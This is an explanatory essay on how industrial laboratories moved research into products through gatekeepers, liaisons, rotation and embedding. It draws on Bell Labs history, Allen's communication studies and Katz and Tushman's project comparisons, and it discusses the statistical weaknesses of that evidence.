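# Technological gatekeepers, liaison roles and researcher rotation in industrial laboratories

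## Why research results stall before reaching products, and the links built after 1945

Industrial companies use technological gatekeepers, appointed liaisons and rotating researchers to carry research results into products. They need these people wherever research groups are kept apart from product groups. A research group mainly produces new knowledge or prototypes and has no responsibility for a product. A product group develops, makes or maintains what the company sells or releases. Management scholars have studied the links between these groups since the 1960s, mainly in large industrial laboratories. Companies that build AI models face a similar problem, because the people who develop safety methods may work in a different group from those who train and release the models.

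Transfer here means that a product group adopts and uses something a research group developed. Handing over a report or giving an impressive demonstration does not count. Gruber and Marquis (1968), in *Research on the Human Factor in the Transfer of Technology*, argued that a technical advance nobody uses adds to the stock of knowledge but has no economic value yet. Managers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research and development company of the American telephone system, similarly distinguished invention from innovation. As Gertner (2026) recounts in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, they considered the transistor of December 1947 an invention, which became an innovation only when it was working at scale in hearing aids, military equipment and the telephone network.

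### How the groups come apart

Companies separate research from product work for good reasons. A product group has a delivery date, and its managers will borrow any capable person nearby to fix an urgent fault. Research that needs five years does not survive many such interruptions. A separate group also lets expensive specialists and equipment serve several product lines at once. The drawback of separation is hard to see at first because the people on both sides still know one another and remember each other's work.

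Something similar happened in the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly in the United States, according to M. H. Cook's 1961 account in the monthly magazine of Bell Laboratories. Before 1925 the engineers worked for Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, at 463 West Street in Manhattan, close to much of the manufacturing. They knew how things were made, and the equipment was simple enough for drawings and specifications to convey most of what a factory needed. Western Electric then moved manufacturing to its Hawthorne plant near Chicago. This did little harm for a while, since most of the engineers already understood production.

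The trouble developed gradually, as the engineering department hired physicists, chemists and mathematicians with graduate training and the equipment grew more precise and complicated. In 1925 Bell Labs became a separate company. Both organizations were growing, and their new recruits lacked the background to understand both development and manufacture. According to Cook, neither company's management worried seriously about this during the 1920s.

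After Western Electric formed a specialized manufacturing-engineering organization in 1926, the companies first tried to solve the problem with elaborate formal arrangements for contacts and correspondence between them. Cook judged that these served only to "widen the gap", because they caused delays, obstructed personal contact and bred misunderstanding. Around 1930 individual supervisors began to replace them with more direct visits and less formal letters, and operations "noticeably improved". Cook's account, written in a house magazine some thirty years later, relies on institutional memory and gives no figure for the improvement.

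The gap in Cook's story lay between designers and a factory, but Bell Labs also had an internal gap between research and development. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, put its workforce at about 11,000, of whom a third were professional scientists and engineers. About 85 percent of those professionals developed specific devices and systems. The research staff numbered about 500 and had their own vice-president. The funding was also separate. Western Electric paid the staff who developed the products it manufactured, while AT&T paid for research and systems engineering, according to *Bell Labs*, an entry at Encyclopedia.com. A research result therefore had to pass from research into development, and then from development into the plant.

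### Why a report or a prototype rarely suffices

A prototype shows that something can work in the hands of the people who built it. They never write down much of what they know, often because they do not realize they know it. This can include how long to wait before the next step, which batch of material to reject, or what a failing sample looks like an hour before it fails. Morris Tanenbaum, a Bell Labs chemist, tested a successful silicon transistor on the evening of March 17, 1955, and wrote in a notebook that it should be "a cinch to make". But the device depended on a tiny sandwich of silicon with controlled impurities, which, according to Gertner, metallurgist colleagues had specially prepared. Tanenbaum could record the result in his notebook, but not the metallurgists' skill. As late as 1962, Nelson described quality control as a serious problem in transistor manufacture.

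Even when research results are written down, readers may interpret them in different ways. Suppose a research report calls a chemical process stable. The chemist who wrote it means that the yield held steady over ten careful runs. A production engineer takes it to mean that the process will run reliably for three shifts a day, with ordinary operators and material from the cheapest supplier. Neither is mistaken or has any reason to ask what the other means. This loss of meaning between groups with different technical language and assumptions is called communication impedance. More documents do not solve the problem, because readers will interpret them by the same assumptions.

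Researchers and product engineers also have different goals and deadlines. A researcher may gain most from a new finding, while a product engineer gains from shipping on time with few faults. An unfamiliar technique can delay the product and add faults. In their summary of an MIT conference, Gruber and Marquis reported an observation by one speaker, McClelland, that scientists' education does not lead them to seek practical uses for their discoveries.

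Finally, the receiving team already has plans. Gruber and Marquis distinguished need from demand. Needs are endless, they wrote, but demand exists only when somebody is willing to commit resources. A product manager can agree that a new method is better and still have no budget or free engineer for it until the year after next. Their example of resistance is the diesel locomotive. When General Motors began developing diesels for long-distance lines, most of the necessary technology already existed, and the first one entered service in 1934 on a railroad whose head, Ralph Budd, had asked for it. The managements of other railroads resisted, so General Motors guaranteed better performance, lent out locomotives that it could not sell, offered maintenance at half the cost for steam and gave long-term credit. A research group with a method that nobody asked for is in much the same position, although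 it is dealing with colleagues rather than another company and usually has less to offer them.

Some projects, though, stall because of a lack of demand rather than poor communication. Gruber and Marquis report that Jack Morton, the Bell Labs vice-president in charge of electronic technology, called the Labs' work on millimeter-wave transmission a "serious failure" because thirty years of technical progress had not met an economic need. Better contact between groups might have exposed the lack of demand sooner, but it could not have created demand.

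### Links made of people

Research on this problem deals mainly with three human links (gatekeepers, appointed liaisons and researcher rotation) and a related arrangement called embedding. A technological gatekeeper has unusually many technical contacts inside and outside the group. Researchers identify gatekeepers from data on who communicates with whom, and gatekeepers may not have a title that reflects the role.

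A liaison, by contrast, is appointed by management. A company might name one engineer to attend both groups' meetings, explain each group's constraints to the other and follow up on unanswered questions.

Rotation is the planned movement of technical staff between research and product groups, for some months or permanently. A researcher who moves with a project brings unwritten know-how and is there when the prototype first malfunctions.

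Embedding places specialists in the team that uses their work, where they share its daily tasks and often its manager. This removes most of the distance between specialist and user, but the team's urgent work may crowd out everything else the specialist was meant to do.

"Boundary spanner" is the general term for anyone who regularly carries information between two groups or organizations. One person can fit several of these descriptions. According to a Science History Institute profile, Tanenbaum moved from the research division of Bell Labs to its device division, and Western Electric later recruited Tanenbaum to lead its new engineering research center. Tanenbaum thus rotated across both gaps in the Bell System, although the profile does not present the moves as a plan to transfer any particular technology.

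### Counting transfers, and how the count can mislead

The most direct measure of whether such a link helps is the transfer rate, the share of completed research projects that a product group adopts within a stated time. If a laboratory completes 20 projects and product groups adopt 8 of them within three years, the three-year transfer rate is 40 percent. If they adopt two more in the fourth year, the four-year rate is 50 percent. Any report of the rate therefore has to include the time limit. It also has to define a completed project, because a laboratory that cancels its doubtful projects early will have a higher rate without transferring anything more. The rate also does not measure value, since one of the 8 projects may be worth more than the other 7 together.

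Now suppose that 10 of the 20 projects solve a problem that some product group has already budgeted for, and the other 10 do not. Product groups adopt 6 of these wanted projects and 2 of the unwanted ones, for the same total of 8. Suppose also that liaisons have no effect. Management has ten liaisons and reasonably assigns them to the wanted projects, where product groups are asking for contact. The transfer rate will then be 60 percent with a liaison and 20 percent without, so liaisons will appear to triple the rate even though they have no effect.

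This is a selection effect, a misleading correlation that arises when links go to projects already likely to succeed. If the managers had drawn lots within each group, giving liaisons to five wanted and five unwanted projects, the expected result would have been 4 adoptions out of 10 both with and without a liaison. Studies of the other links face the same problem. Well-connected engineers may choose promising work, and a researcher is more likely to agree to move with a project that already has a willing recipient. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If managers send liaisons only to projects in trouble, a useful link will look harmful.

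Early evidence on innovation had a related weakness. Gruber and Marquis cite a study by Myers of 567 commercially successful innovations from 121 firms. Two-thirds of the technical information that the innovators needed was readily available to them, and about half of the innovations relied on information from inside the firm. Because the sample included only successes, these figures do not show that firms already hold the knowledge they need and only have to connect the right people. The firms may have had just as much information available for the ideas that failed.

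### Branch laboratories and Morton's barriers and bonds

Companies still acted on experience, and Bell Labs had a good deal of experience with placing development groups in factories. It had long kept a cable development group at the Hawthorne plant, and it added similar groups when Western Electric built plants at Kearny, New Jersey, and at Baltimore. During the Second World War it set up many more laboratories inside factories for military work. A core of Bell Labs engineers worked there with Western Electric engineers and draftsmen, and staff of both companies moved around on temporary assignments. They made thousands of design changes while interrupting production as little as possible.

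Most of the wartime units closed in 1945. Western Electric then built large new plants, and Bell Labs established permanent branch laboratories in them, including one at Allentown, Pennsylvania, where the plant made electronic devices. Cook writes that these branches at first served mainly as liaison between the designers at the home laboratories and the factory engineers. Later they took over routine engineering of existing products and minor development, and they increasingly completed the production designs themselves.

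A project that began at the home laboratories went through its fundamental development there, near the research groups. Engineers at the branch and in the plant followed it through letters, telephone calls and visits. Once experimental models had proved the main features, responsibility normally passed to the plant location, and the home laboratories stayed involved as needed. At the branch, engineers from both companies settled questions such as whether a part should be metal or plastic and how closely its dimensions had to match the drawing. Western Electric engineers often transferred to the branch's staff to learn development firsthand. Both sides could work from the same drawings, and preparation for manufacture could start before the design was finished.

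By 1961 there were eleven branch laboratories in Western Electric plants, with more than 1,700 Bell Labs employees and about 1,500 contract and Western Electric staff. Those Bell Labs employees made up roughly 15 percent of its workforce, using Nelson's figure for the total. The staffing figures show how many people the company was willing to place near production, but they do not measure the rate of transfer, and Cook offers no comparison with products that lacked a branch laboratory. The branches also mostly linked development, rather than research, to manufacture.

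Morton, who wrote about managing innovation in the article *A systems approach to the innovation process* (1967) and the book *Organizing for Innovation* (1971), proposed a general rule for both crossings. Groups can be separated by organization, with different managers and budgets, or by location. He called either separation a barrier, and a shared organization or site a bond. He advised pairing each barrier with a bond of the other kind, because two barriers would leave the groups strangers to each other, while two bonds would bring back the original danger that urgent product work would displace the research.

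| Groups | Organization | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development at the home laboratories | Separate divisions: barrier | Same site: bond |
| Home laboratories and a branch laboratory | Same company: bond | Different cities: barrier |
| Branch laboratory and Western Electric plant | Different companies: barrier | Same plant: bond |

The resident groups of the 1920s and 1930s predate Morton's writings, and Cook describes the branch system as a practical compromise reached after more than thirty-five years of experience and experiment. So the rule looks more like a tidy summary of what engineers and managers had already found workable than the origin of the practice. It covers where to put people, but it does not guarantee that they will talk or that a product group will adopt anything.

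Systems engineers, who made up about a tenth of the Labs' staff, were another link besides the branches, as Gilliam describes in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*. They studied new research and the working telephone system, and judged which applications were possible, necessary and economical. Mervin Kelly, who ran the Labs after the war, drew them largely from research, development and operations. Researchers could not refuse a request for help from the applied staff. By the 1990s, about half of the researchers worked full-time in partnership with other parts of AT&T, according to a passage by the Nobel laureate Arno Penzias reproduced in Wright's *Looking sideways*.

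Gertner attributes much of Bell Labs' success to these links. In this account, the "ultimate secret" was a structure that could move research into Western Electric's factories and from there into AT&T's network. That is plausible, but Bell Labs also had, as Gertner notes, an assured customer, decades without serious competition and, by the early 1980s, a budget of $2 billion a year. With only one company and no comparison, nobody can say how much of its success came from the links and how much from the monopoly.

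Morton's own career is just as hard to interpret. Sparks's memorial tribute, *Jack Andrew Morton 1913-1971*, credits Morton with leading the team that brought the first economically and technically feasible transistor into manufacture, a full transfer from research to production. Riordan (2006), in *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip*, acknowledges that achievement but argues that Morton failed to see the potential of microchips and of large-scale integration, which puts very many circuit elements on one chip, and that the mistake hurt AT&T. According to Riordan, Morton was so forceful and intimidating that wrong decisions went unchallenged. This criticism of Morton's judgment and manner doesn't refute the rule of pairing barriers with bonds, but it suggests something the rule omits. Good links carry a poor choice of technology into production as readily as a good one, and they carry objections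 back only if people dare to raise them.

Practitioners at other companies were reaching similar conclusions about people and documents. In *Technology transfer in practice*, Bieber (1969), of Esso Research and Engineering, the oil company's research arm, wrote that large laboratories often wasted good research because no innovation came of it. He argued that people, rather than organization charts and formal reports, are the main carriers of technology. This fits Cook's account of the formal arrangements of the 1920s very well, but it was a practitioner's belief that had not yet been tested. The organizers of the MIT conference had also started by assuming that the problem lay with people rather than with the indexing of information. Thomas Allen, an MIT researcher who was already studying how engineers communicate, would later teach that moving people is the most effective way to move knowledge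 and that documents are at best an auxiliary means. A direct test of Bieber's claim would have to compare projects with similar prospects and similar documents but different amounts of personal contact, and count how many of them a product group adopted.

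## How the gatekeeper was discovered, 1963–1977

Thomas Allen's research at MIT came close to the first half of such a test. Allen and a small group of colleagues looked for cases in which two or more laboratories had worked on the same problem at the same time, then compared where each laboratory got its ideas and whose solution was better. The group had been doing this for about five years when Allen described the work in *Organizational Aspects of Information Flow in Technology* (1968), so it began around 1963. The group recorded which solution a judge preferred, not whether a product group adopted it, so the research never reached the second half of the test. The gatekeeper first appeared in this research as a possible explanation for an odd result.

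### The twin projects

The US government sometimes paid several industrial laboratories to work on the same problem. Allen saw this as similar to a psychology experiment in which many people get the same puzzle and judges rank their answers. Nobody had a satisfactory absolute measure of a research project's quality, but a competent judge could say fairly easily which of two antenna designs was better.

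Allen's *The Differential Performance of Information Channels in the Transfer of Technology* (1966) reported on 19 such projects covering nine problems. Most concerned space hardware, such as a vehicle to roam the Moon or a small rocket engine for maneuvering spacecraft. One pair of laboratories investigated a fundamental question in optics, and Allen counted the people in those two laboratories as scientists and everyone else as engineers.

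For each problem, the researchers divided the government's work statement into subproblems, usually subsystems such as the power supply. Every week the lead engineer on each subproblem received a form listing the approaches under consideration and circled the probability that each would be adopted. In Allen's example, an engineer who thought two ways of making a rendezvous at Uranus equally likely would circle 0.5 for both. Over the months, the probability for one approach would rise to 1.0 and the others would fall to zero. When the project ended, the researchers plotted these estimates, showed the engineer the plot to aid recall, and asked where each idea had come from. The government's technical monitor for the contract then told them in confidence how well each laboratory had done on each subproblem.

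Allen sorted the sources of ideas into eight channels. When several channels contributed to one idea, he gave each equal credit. The monitors preferred one laboratory's solution to the other's in 27 of the 82 pairs of subproblems. In the rest, the scores were tied or Allen had no evaluation.

| Source of ideas | Suggestions engineers received | Share they accepted | Share of the 27 better solutions using it | Share of the 27 worse solutions using it |
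|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 53 | 40% | 11% | 22% |
| Outside experts, such as consultants | 67 | 48% | 7% | 26% |
| Vendors | 101 | 33% | 30% | 30% |
| The customer | 132 | 31% | 56% | 44% |
| Laboratory colleagues outside the project | 44 | 55% | 22% | 15% |
| Other research in the company | 37 | 54% | 22% | 7% |
| Own analysis and experiments | 216 | 33% | 44% | 52% |
| Personal experience | 56 | 30% | 11% | 11% |

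Engineers got only 53 of about 700 ideas from the literature. They used it twice as often for the worse solutions as for the better ones, although that difference could easily be due to chance. In the two optics laboratories, by contrast, scientists used the literature more than any other source and took nothing from vendors or the customer.

Engineers accepted nearly half of the suggestions they received from outside experts, which Allen attributed to a readiness to believe anyone they considered an expert. Yet outside experts contributed to 26 percent of the worse solutions and only 7 percent of the better ones. Sources inside the laboratory contributed more often to the better solutions. The monitors preferred seven of the eight solutions that used colleagues or other company research but no outside experts or vendors, and only six of the sixteen that used outside experts or vendors but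 neither of the inside sources.

These are small numbers. Allen put the probability of getting such a difference by chance below 3 percent, but a standard chi-squared test on the same counts gives about 6 percent. Allen's other evidence strengthens the case. Among all the approaches the engineers considered, not just the ones they chose, other company research accounted for 15 percent of the ideas on the winning side and 3.5 percent on the losing side. Allen had also studied 15 competitions for research and development contracts, and in 14 of them, teams that relied more on outside sources tended to write proposals that the judges rated lower.

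Allen did not think that talking to a consultant made a design worse. A team that lacks the necessary knowledge is more likely both to seek outside help and to produce a poor design. In the proposal competitions, laboratories with smaller technical staffs did use outsiders more. This kind of selection effect can make a useful liaison look harmful, and comparing twin projects does not remove it, because the teams differ even when the problem is the same.

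Weak teams looked for outside help, but outside experts did not make up for what the teams lacked. Allen thought it unlikely that these experts knew less than the team's own colleagues. The more plausible explanation was communication impedance at the edge of the organization, which Allen traced to the "coding scheme" that people who work together develop for describing problems.

Academic scientists seemed at first to contradict this. Allen cited a study by Hagstrom of 179 prominent researchers, in which those who communicated more outside their departments also published more, and this association was much stronger than the one for communication within the department. But Hagstrom had counted only contacts within the same discipline. A mathematician probably shares more assumptions with mathematicians at other universities than an aerospace engineer shares with engineers at a rival company,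 so being in different departments probably did little to hinder communication between the academics.

If impedance was the problem, outside information might enter a laboratory best through a few people who understood the language used both inside and outside it. Allen called them "technological gatekeepers". As of 1966, nobody in the twin-project study had identified one, and the paper refers only to their "possible existence".

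### Why engineers did not just ask a colleague

The twin projects had shown that colleagues elsewhere in the laboratory were a good source of ideas but that engineers seldom used them. Allen, Gerstenfeld and Gerstberger examined both findings in *The Problem of Internal Consulting in Research and Development Organizations* (1968). Engineers on three pairs of twin projects reported each week how often they had communicated with each colleague on a printed list. The projects contained eight subproblems, so there were eight better performers to compare with eight worse ones.

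The better and worse performers both consulted about two teammates on average, but the better performers also consulted an average of 2.5 people outside both the project and their own specialty. Only one of the eight worse performers consulted anyone in that category, and that engineer consulted just one person. The contrast is striking, but eight pairs is a tiny sample, and a capable engineer may simply know more people worth asking.

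To find out why such contact was rare, Allen and colleagues followed 19 engineers at a large aerospace company through 111 searches for information. The engineers went first to colleagues in the laboratory 31 times and to written sources 39 times. Based on how much they used each source overall, the expected numbers were about 42 and 25.

Interviews suggested an explanation. An engineer's standing depends on a reputation for technical competence, and asking a colleague a question reveals ignorance to somebody the engineer will keep working with, which is not true of an outside consultant. "Literature is frequently used to keep other people from knowing how little you know", one engineer told the researchers. Many engineers preferred to put technical questions to people they already knew from borrowing equipment or playing bridge at lunch. A laboratory can therefore employ an expert on the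 right subject and get little benefit if nobody feels comfortable asking that person for help.

### Mapping who talks to whom

Finding gatekeepers required data on whole laboratories rather than single projects. *Information flow in an R & D laboratory* (Allen and Cohen, 1966) covered one laboratory, and the version published in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1969 covered two.

They used a modified form of sociometry, a method of mapping a group from its members' reports about one another. In a typical study, researchers ask every member to name the people with whom they discuss technical matters. They then draw each person as a point, with a line to everyone that person named. Most points have a few lines, and some have a great many. Suppose 12 of the 30 engineers in a laboratory name Ruth, while most of the others are named by only two or three colleagues. Sociologists would call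 Ruth a sociometric star.

So far this shows only that Ruth is a popular source of technical advice. Allen and Cohen then compared the stars with everyone else in the laboratory and found that the stars either had more contact with people outside the organization or read more of the literature. This was a real finding, because the definition of a star doesn't require outside contacts. Many later writers defined a gatekeeper as someone with strong links both inside and outside the organization, so the gatekeepers in their studies have outside contacts by definition.

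The maps also showed that the network followed both the structure of the work and the laboratory's social relations, which fits the engineers' remarks about bridge games.

These results led to the idea of a two-step flow. A gatekeeper first learns of a development from a journal or an acquaintance elsewhere, then explains it to colleagues in terms they can use. Sociologists had already described election news spreading in a similar way, from newspapers and radio to a few attentive voters, and from those voters to many others. In the laboratory, explaining a development matters as much as passing it on, because the gatekeeper has to overcome the communication barrier that outside experts failed to overcome in the twin projects.

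The two-step flow was still an inference, because the data recorded who consulted whom, who read a lot and who knew outsiders, but did not trace a particular piece of information from a journal through a gatekeeper to the engineer who used it. The "either" in Allen and Cohen's result also suggests that the role varied, since one star might depend mainly on reading and another on conversation. In a paper for a conference at Johns Hopkins University in October 1969, Allen compared three very different roles in bringing in and spreading technical information.

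Later data from more laboratories supported the basic pattern. Course slides on Allen's research at MIT OpenCourseWare compare high communicators with their colleagues. On average, high communicators read more refereed journals, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of ten laboratories. They also had more regular informal contacts outside the organization, a difference that was significant in all seven laboratories compared. Six laboratories appear in both comparisons, so in at least five of them high communicators as a group both read more and had more outside contacts.

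### What gatekeepers were like

The same slides describe gatekeepers as among the best technical performers in the organization, not "just communicators". Most were first-level supervisors or had no supervisory post, and few were senior managers. Few were on the technical ladder, the separate promotion track that some companies use to recognize technical excellence in engineers who do not want to manage. According to the slides, everyone knew who the gatekeepers were, and they were at least receptive to people who came with questions.

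Allen's research on international gatekeepers, published with Piepmeier and Cooney in 1971, shows why contacts inside a company matter as much as contacts outside it. Visiting engineers from abroad had a great deal of contact with their home countries but too little with the engineers around them to keep the company informed about foreign technology. The people who did so were usually engineers and scientists who had worked abroad and come back.

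The slides also state that management cannot create gatekeepers. The evidence here supports only the narrower claim that the gatekeepers in these laboratories emerged without being appointed. None of these studies tested appointing people to the role, as the British glassmaker Pilkington later did.

Being a gatekeeper seems to depend more on the person than on the post. The best evidence that gatekeepers are not just whoever is on an interesting project in the year of the survey comes from *A longitudinal analysis of technical communication in research and development* (Taylor, 1977), which examined communication among 184 engineers in one high-technology laboratory over five years. During that time management reorganized the laboratory, engineers took on new assignments and the membership of groups changed, but the identification of gatekeepers remained consistent. This is reassuring for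 a company, but it also means that when a gatekeeper resigns, the company may lose contacts that a successor cannot take over.

Data from six firms in three industries, published in 1979, showed that gatekeepers also existed where technology changed more slowly, and that they had many of the same characteristics as gatekeepers in fast-moving fields.

By the late 1970s, there was good evidence that gatekeepers existed and stayed recognizable for years, but almost no direct evidence that they improved anybody's results. The twin-project studies had compared the quality of solutions without identifying gatekeepers, and the network studies that identified them had not compared what their laboratories achieved. Gatekeepers performed well themselves, but this does not show that they helped others, because an excellent engineer is likely to read widely, know people elsewhere and attract questions,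 whether or not the answers make a difference to anyone's project. Researchers began comparing projects with and without gatekeepers only at the end of the decade.

### How far apart people sit

Allen's other well-known finding concerns distance. *Research laboratory architecture and the structuring of communications* (Allen and Fusfeld, 1974) discussed the subject three years before Allen gathered more than a decade of research into the book *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977). Allen measured the distance between the desks of pairs of people in a laboratory and calculated the probability that they communicated about technical matters at least once a week.

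The resulting graph is now called the Allen curve. The probability of technical communication is highest for people within a few meters of each other, falls quickly with distance, and then flattens out near zero. The usual cutoff, beyond which weekly communication becomes unlikely, is 50 meters. *What Is the Allen Curve?* notes that Kabo and colleagues put Allen's steep drop at 30 meters in a 2014 article in *Research Policy*. The difference is fairly minor, because a smooth curve has no exact threshold and both distances fit inside one large building.

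This curve is the main evidence for seating researchers with product teams. If it holds, a research group at the far end of a site is hardly more likely to talk weekly with the product group than a research group in another city. Morton's rule, which treats a shared site as a bond, would then need to define "the same place" much more narrowly.

The curve, however, probably overstates what a company would gain by moving desks. Managers usually seat people together because their work already overlaps, so some of the extra conversation among neighbors comes from the work itself. Allen was aware of the difference, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare plot pairs within a department separately from pairs in different departments. According to the textbook *Managing Research, Development, and Innovation*, Szilagyi and Holland (1980) also found that communication becomes considerably more likely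 as co-workers sit closer together. Both results measure conversation, not what a product group adopted.

Divisional boundaries, as well as distance, limited communication. The 19 aerospace engineers whom Allen and colleagues followed worked in two divisions of the same company, a few miles apart. They reported receiving information 280 times, but only five of those occasions involved another division. When asked about any project, past or present, 15 of the 19 said they had used a contact in another division. In 13 of those cases, the engineer or a colleague had moved between the divisions. An engineer who knew one person in the other division could telephone that person and ask who the right expert was.

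These links faded with time. Allen and colleagues cited Kanno's study of a Japanese chemical company that regularly moved engineers between divisions. Engineers who had moved within the past year were in touch with other divisions significantly more often than their colleagues, but those who had moved earlier had no more contact than engineers who had never moved.

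## When gatekeepers help a project and when they do not, 1977–1983

The main comparisons of projects with and without gatekeepers come from one industrial laboratory. Ralph Katz of MIT and Michael Tushman of Columbia University studied it in the 1970s, with some help from Allen, and returned about five years later. The laboratory belonged to a large corporation in the American Midwest and was separate from the company's other sites. In *External Communication and Project Performance*, Katz and Tushman (1979) reported a staff of 735, including 345 professionals, mostly engineers and scientists. The professionals worked in seven departments on 61 projects, none on more than one.

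On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work, inside or outside the laboratory, and how many times. They left out social conversation and anything written. The response rate was 93 percent, and both parties reported 68 percent of the conversations inside the laboratory. Conversations with outsiders had no such check, although identifying gatekeepers depended on them. Because the logs left out reading, an engineer who kept up with the field mainly through journals, as some of Allen and Cohen's stars may have done, would not have counted as a gatekeeper here.

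To measure performance, Katz and Tushman interviewed the seven department managers and two laboratory directors separately. Each used a seven-point scale to rate the overall technical performance of the projects they knew well enough to judge. They could consider schedule, budget, innovativeness, adaptability and cooperation with other parts of the company. An average of 4.7 managers rated each project, and the averaged ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.81, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. That is good agreement, but managers in the same laboratory can agree on a mistaken rating.

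Members classified their own projects as research, development or technical service. Research meant creating new knowledge or concepts, without developing them for use. Development meant combining feasible ideas into a distinctly new product or process. Technical service meant improving existing products or opening new markets for them. The comparisons cover 60 of the 61 projects: 14 in research, 23 in development and 23 in technical service. Katz and Tushman published at least six papers from these logs, so agreement among the papers is not independent confirmation.

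### Local and universal tasks

Katz and Tushman (1979) found in *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics* that the value of outside contact depended on the type of work. Research projects that had more contact with outside professionals and consultants had higher ratings. For development projects, outside contact was not significantly related to ratings.

Research projects also tended to do better when members shared contact with outside professionals fairly evenly, while development projects tended to do better when a few people handled most of the contact with outside consultants, although the evidence for this was weaker. Useful gatekeepers would produce this pattern in development projects, but a few people can also dominate a project's outside contacts without passing anything on to their colleagues. Katz and Tushman later described these results, and those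 of a 1979 paper by Allen, Tushman and Denis Lee, as only indirect support for the idea that gatekeepers improve performance.

Allen, Katz and Tushman favored the explanation that outsiders understand some kinds of work much better than others. Specialists everywhere understand a universal task in the same way, so a physicist who studies how cracks spread through glass can discuss the problem with a physicist at almost any university. A local task depends on one organization's own products and constraints. For example, a development team may need a coating that hardens in eight seconds because that is how long the product spends in the company's oven. A consultant might recommend a tougher coating that takes a minute, which is good advice about coatings but useless on that production line. The engineers may never have mentioned the oven, because everyone they normally talk to already knows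 about it.

Katz and Tushman noted that engineers do not learn at university how to be an engineer at DuPont, General Motors or Westinghouse. They have to learn that at the company, and doing so makes it easier to talk to colleagues and harder to talk to anyone else. Communication impedance should therefore be low for research and high for development. A gatekeeper who understands the language of both the company and the outside world should be most useful in development.

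The ratings are consistent with this, but they could also result from the selection effect Allen suspected in the twin projects. If development teams call more outsiders when they are in trouble, outside contact will look useless even if it helps. A research team with a striking result will probably get more calls and invitations from outside, which would make contact look more useful than it is.

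### Twenty gatekeepers

Katz and Tushman defined gatekeepers as people who ranked in the top fifth both for conversations within the department and for conversations outside the company. Even if the two kinds of contact were unrelated, about 14 of 345 people would qualify, because one-fifth of one-fifth is 4 percent.

The laboratory actually had 20 gatekeepers, one in each of 20 projects. Fifteen of them supervised their projects and five did not, according to the figures in *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Boundary Spanning and Project Supervision* by Katz and Tushman (1982). If inside and outside contact were unrelated, there would be 20 or more gatekeepers roughly 3 percent of the time. So people who talked a lot inside the laboratory were probably somewhat more likely to talk a lot outside it, but there were only about six more gatekeepers than chance would produce. Someone who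 has both kinds of contact by coincidence can still carry information between them.

Across all types of work, the 20 projects with a gatekeeper had an average performance rating of 4.70 and the 40 without one averaged 4.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But development projects with a gatekeeper tended to be rated higher than those without (a correlation of +0.51), while research projects with one tended to be rated lower (−0.47). In technical service there was no significant difference.

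Katz and Tushman (1980), in *The Influence of Gatekeepers on Project Performance in a Major R&D Facility*, treated both the negative correlation for research projects and the positive one for development projects as statistically significant. The research result is fragile because only five research projects had a gatekeeper and nine did not. In a standard two-sided test, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9 percent of the time, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.80 to +0.08. For development, with eight projects that had a gatekeeper and 15 that did not, the interval runs from +0.12 to +0.76. The data therefore support a link between gatekeepers and better development projects fairly well, but a link with worse research projects only weakly. The evidence that the relationship differs by type of work is firmer, since chance would produce differences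 that large among the three types only about 1.3 percent of the time.

Even if the research result is real, the gatekeepers may not have done any harm. Katz and Tushman thought that members of good research teams could talk to outsiders directly and so acted as "their own gatekeepers". In their data, research projects that talked more with outside professionals also tended to talk less with the rest of their own division (a correlation of −0.50), so they would be less likely to include anyone who ranked high on both kinds of contact. The lack of a gatekeeper could therefore be a sign that a team talked more with outsiders, and research projects that did so tended to get higher ratings.

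The best argument that the development result does not just reflect the gatekeepers' own talent is that gatekeepers were not associated with higher ratings in research or technical service projects, where a strong engineer should help too. The same argument applies to the worry that managers simply gave higher marks to projects with well-known people. Katz and Tushman also found no significant differences in age, education or time on the project between the groups they compared, but none of these is a good measure of ability.

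### Passing on information, or helping others to get it

A gatekeeper might help a project in at least two ways. One is to pass outside information on to colleagues, in the two-step flow that Allen and Cohen's work had suggested. The other is to help colleagues deal with outsiders themselves, for instance by suggesting whom to call or explaining what a supplier's engineer probably meant. If gatekeepers only passed on information, their colleagues' own outside conversations would be no more useful than those of engineers in projects without one.

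To compare these possibilities, Katz and Tushman calculated the correlation between a project's outside contact and its rating. They then repeated the calculation, leaving out the gatekeeper's conversations or, in projects without a gatekeeper, the supervisor's.

| Projects | Number | Correlation for all members | Correlation without the gatekeeper or supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, with a gatekeeper | 5 | +0.53 | +0.37 |
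| Research, without | 9 | +0.46 | +0.70 |
| Development, with a gatekeeper | 8 | +0.31 | +0.55 |
| Development, without | 15 | −0.45 | −0.21 |
| Technical service, with a gatekeeper | 7 | +0.31 | +0.64 |
| Technical service, without | 16 | −0.19 | −0.03 |

Among development projects without a gatekeeper, those with more outside contact had lower ratings. When a project had a gatekeeper, more outside contact was associated with higher ratings, even after the researchers excluded the gatekeeper's own conversations. Technical service projects showed the same pattern. Ordinary engineers on local tasks therefore seem to have benefited more from talking to outsiders when a gatekeeper worked with them.

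If coaching does occur, a company gets more from a gatekeeper than that person's own contacts, but the logs recorded only who talked to whom, so they contain no direct evidence of it. The groups are also tiny. A correlation of +0.55 among eight projects is compatible with a true value between about −0.25 and +0.90. Katz and Tushman called their findings "not conclusive".

Katz and Tushman found that not every supervisor could do a gatekeeper's job, although 15 of the 20 gatekeepers were supervisors. When supervisors were not gatekeepers, the more they talked to outsiders, the lower their projects were rated, with correlations of −0.51 in development and −0.34 in technical service. For supervisors who were gatekeepers, the correlations were +0.37 and +0.77, although these come from only six and five projects. Katz and Tushman concluded that supervisors who are not gatekeepers face the same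 communication impedance as their teams, and that their rank does not reduce it.

Again, a supervisor whose project is failing has good reason to telephone suppliers and consultants. The definition of a gatekeeper may also contribute to the result. A supervisor who has a lot of outside contact but does not qualify as a gatekeeper must have too little contact inside the department, so the low ratings may reflect weak inside contact more than trouble understanding outsiders. Earlier studies that Katz and Tushman cited had found that people with many outside contacts were often isolated from their colleagues and performed poorly, unless they were gatekeepers. The study had too few gatekeepers without supervisory posts to test whether being a supervisor made a gatekeeper more useful.

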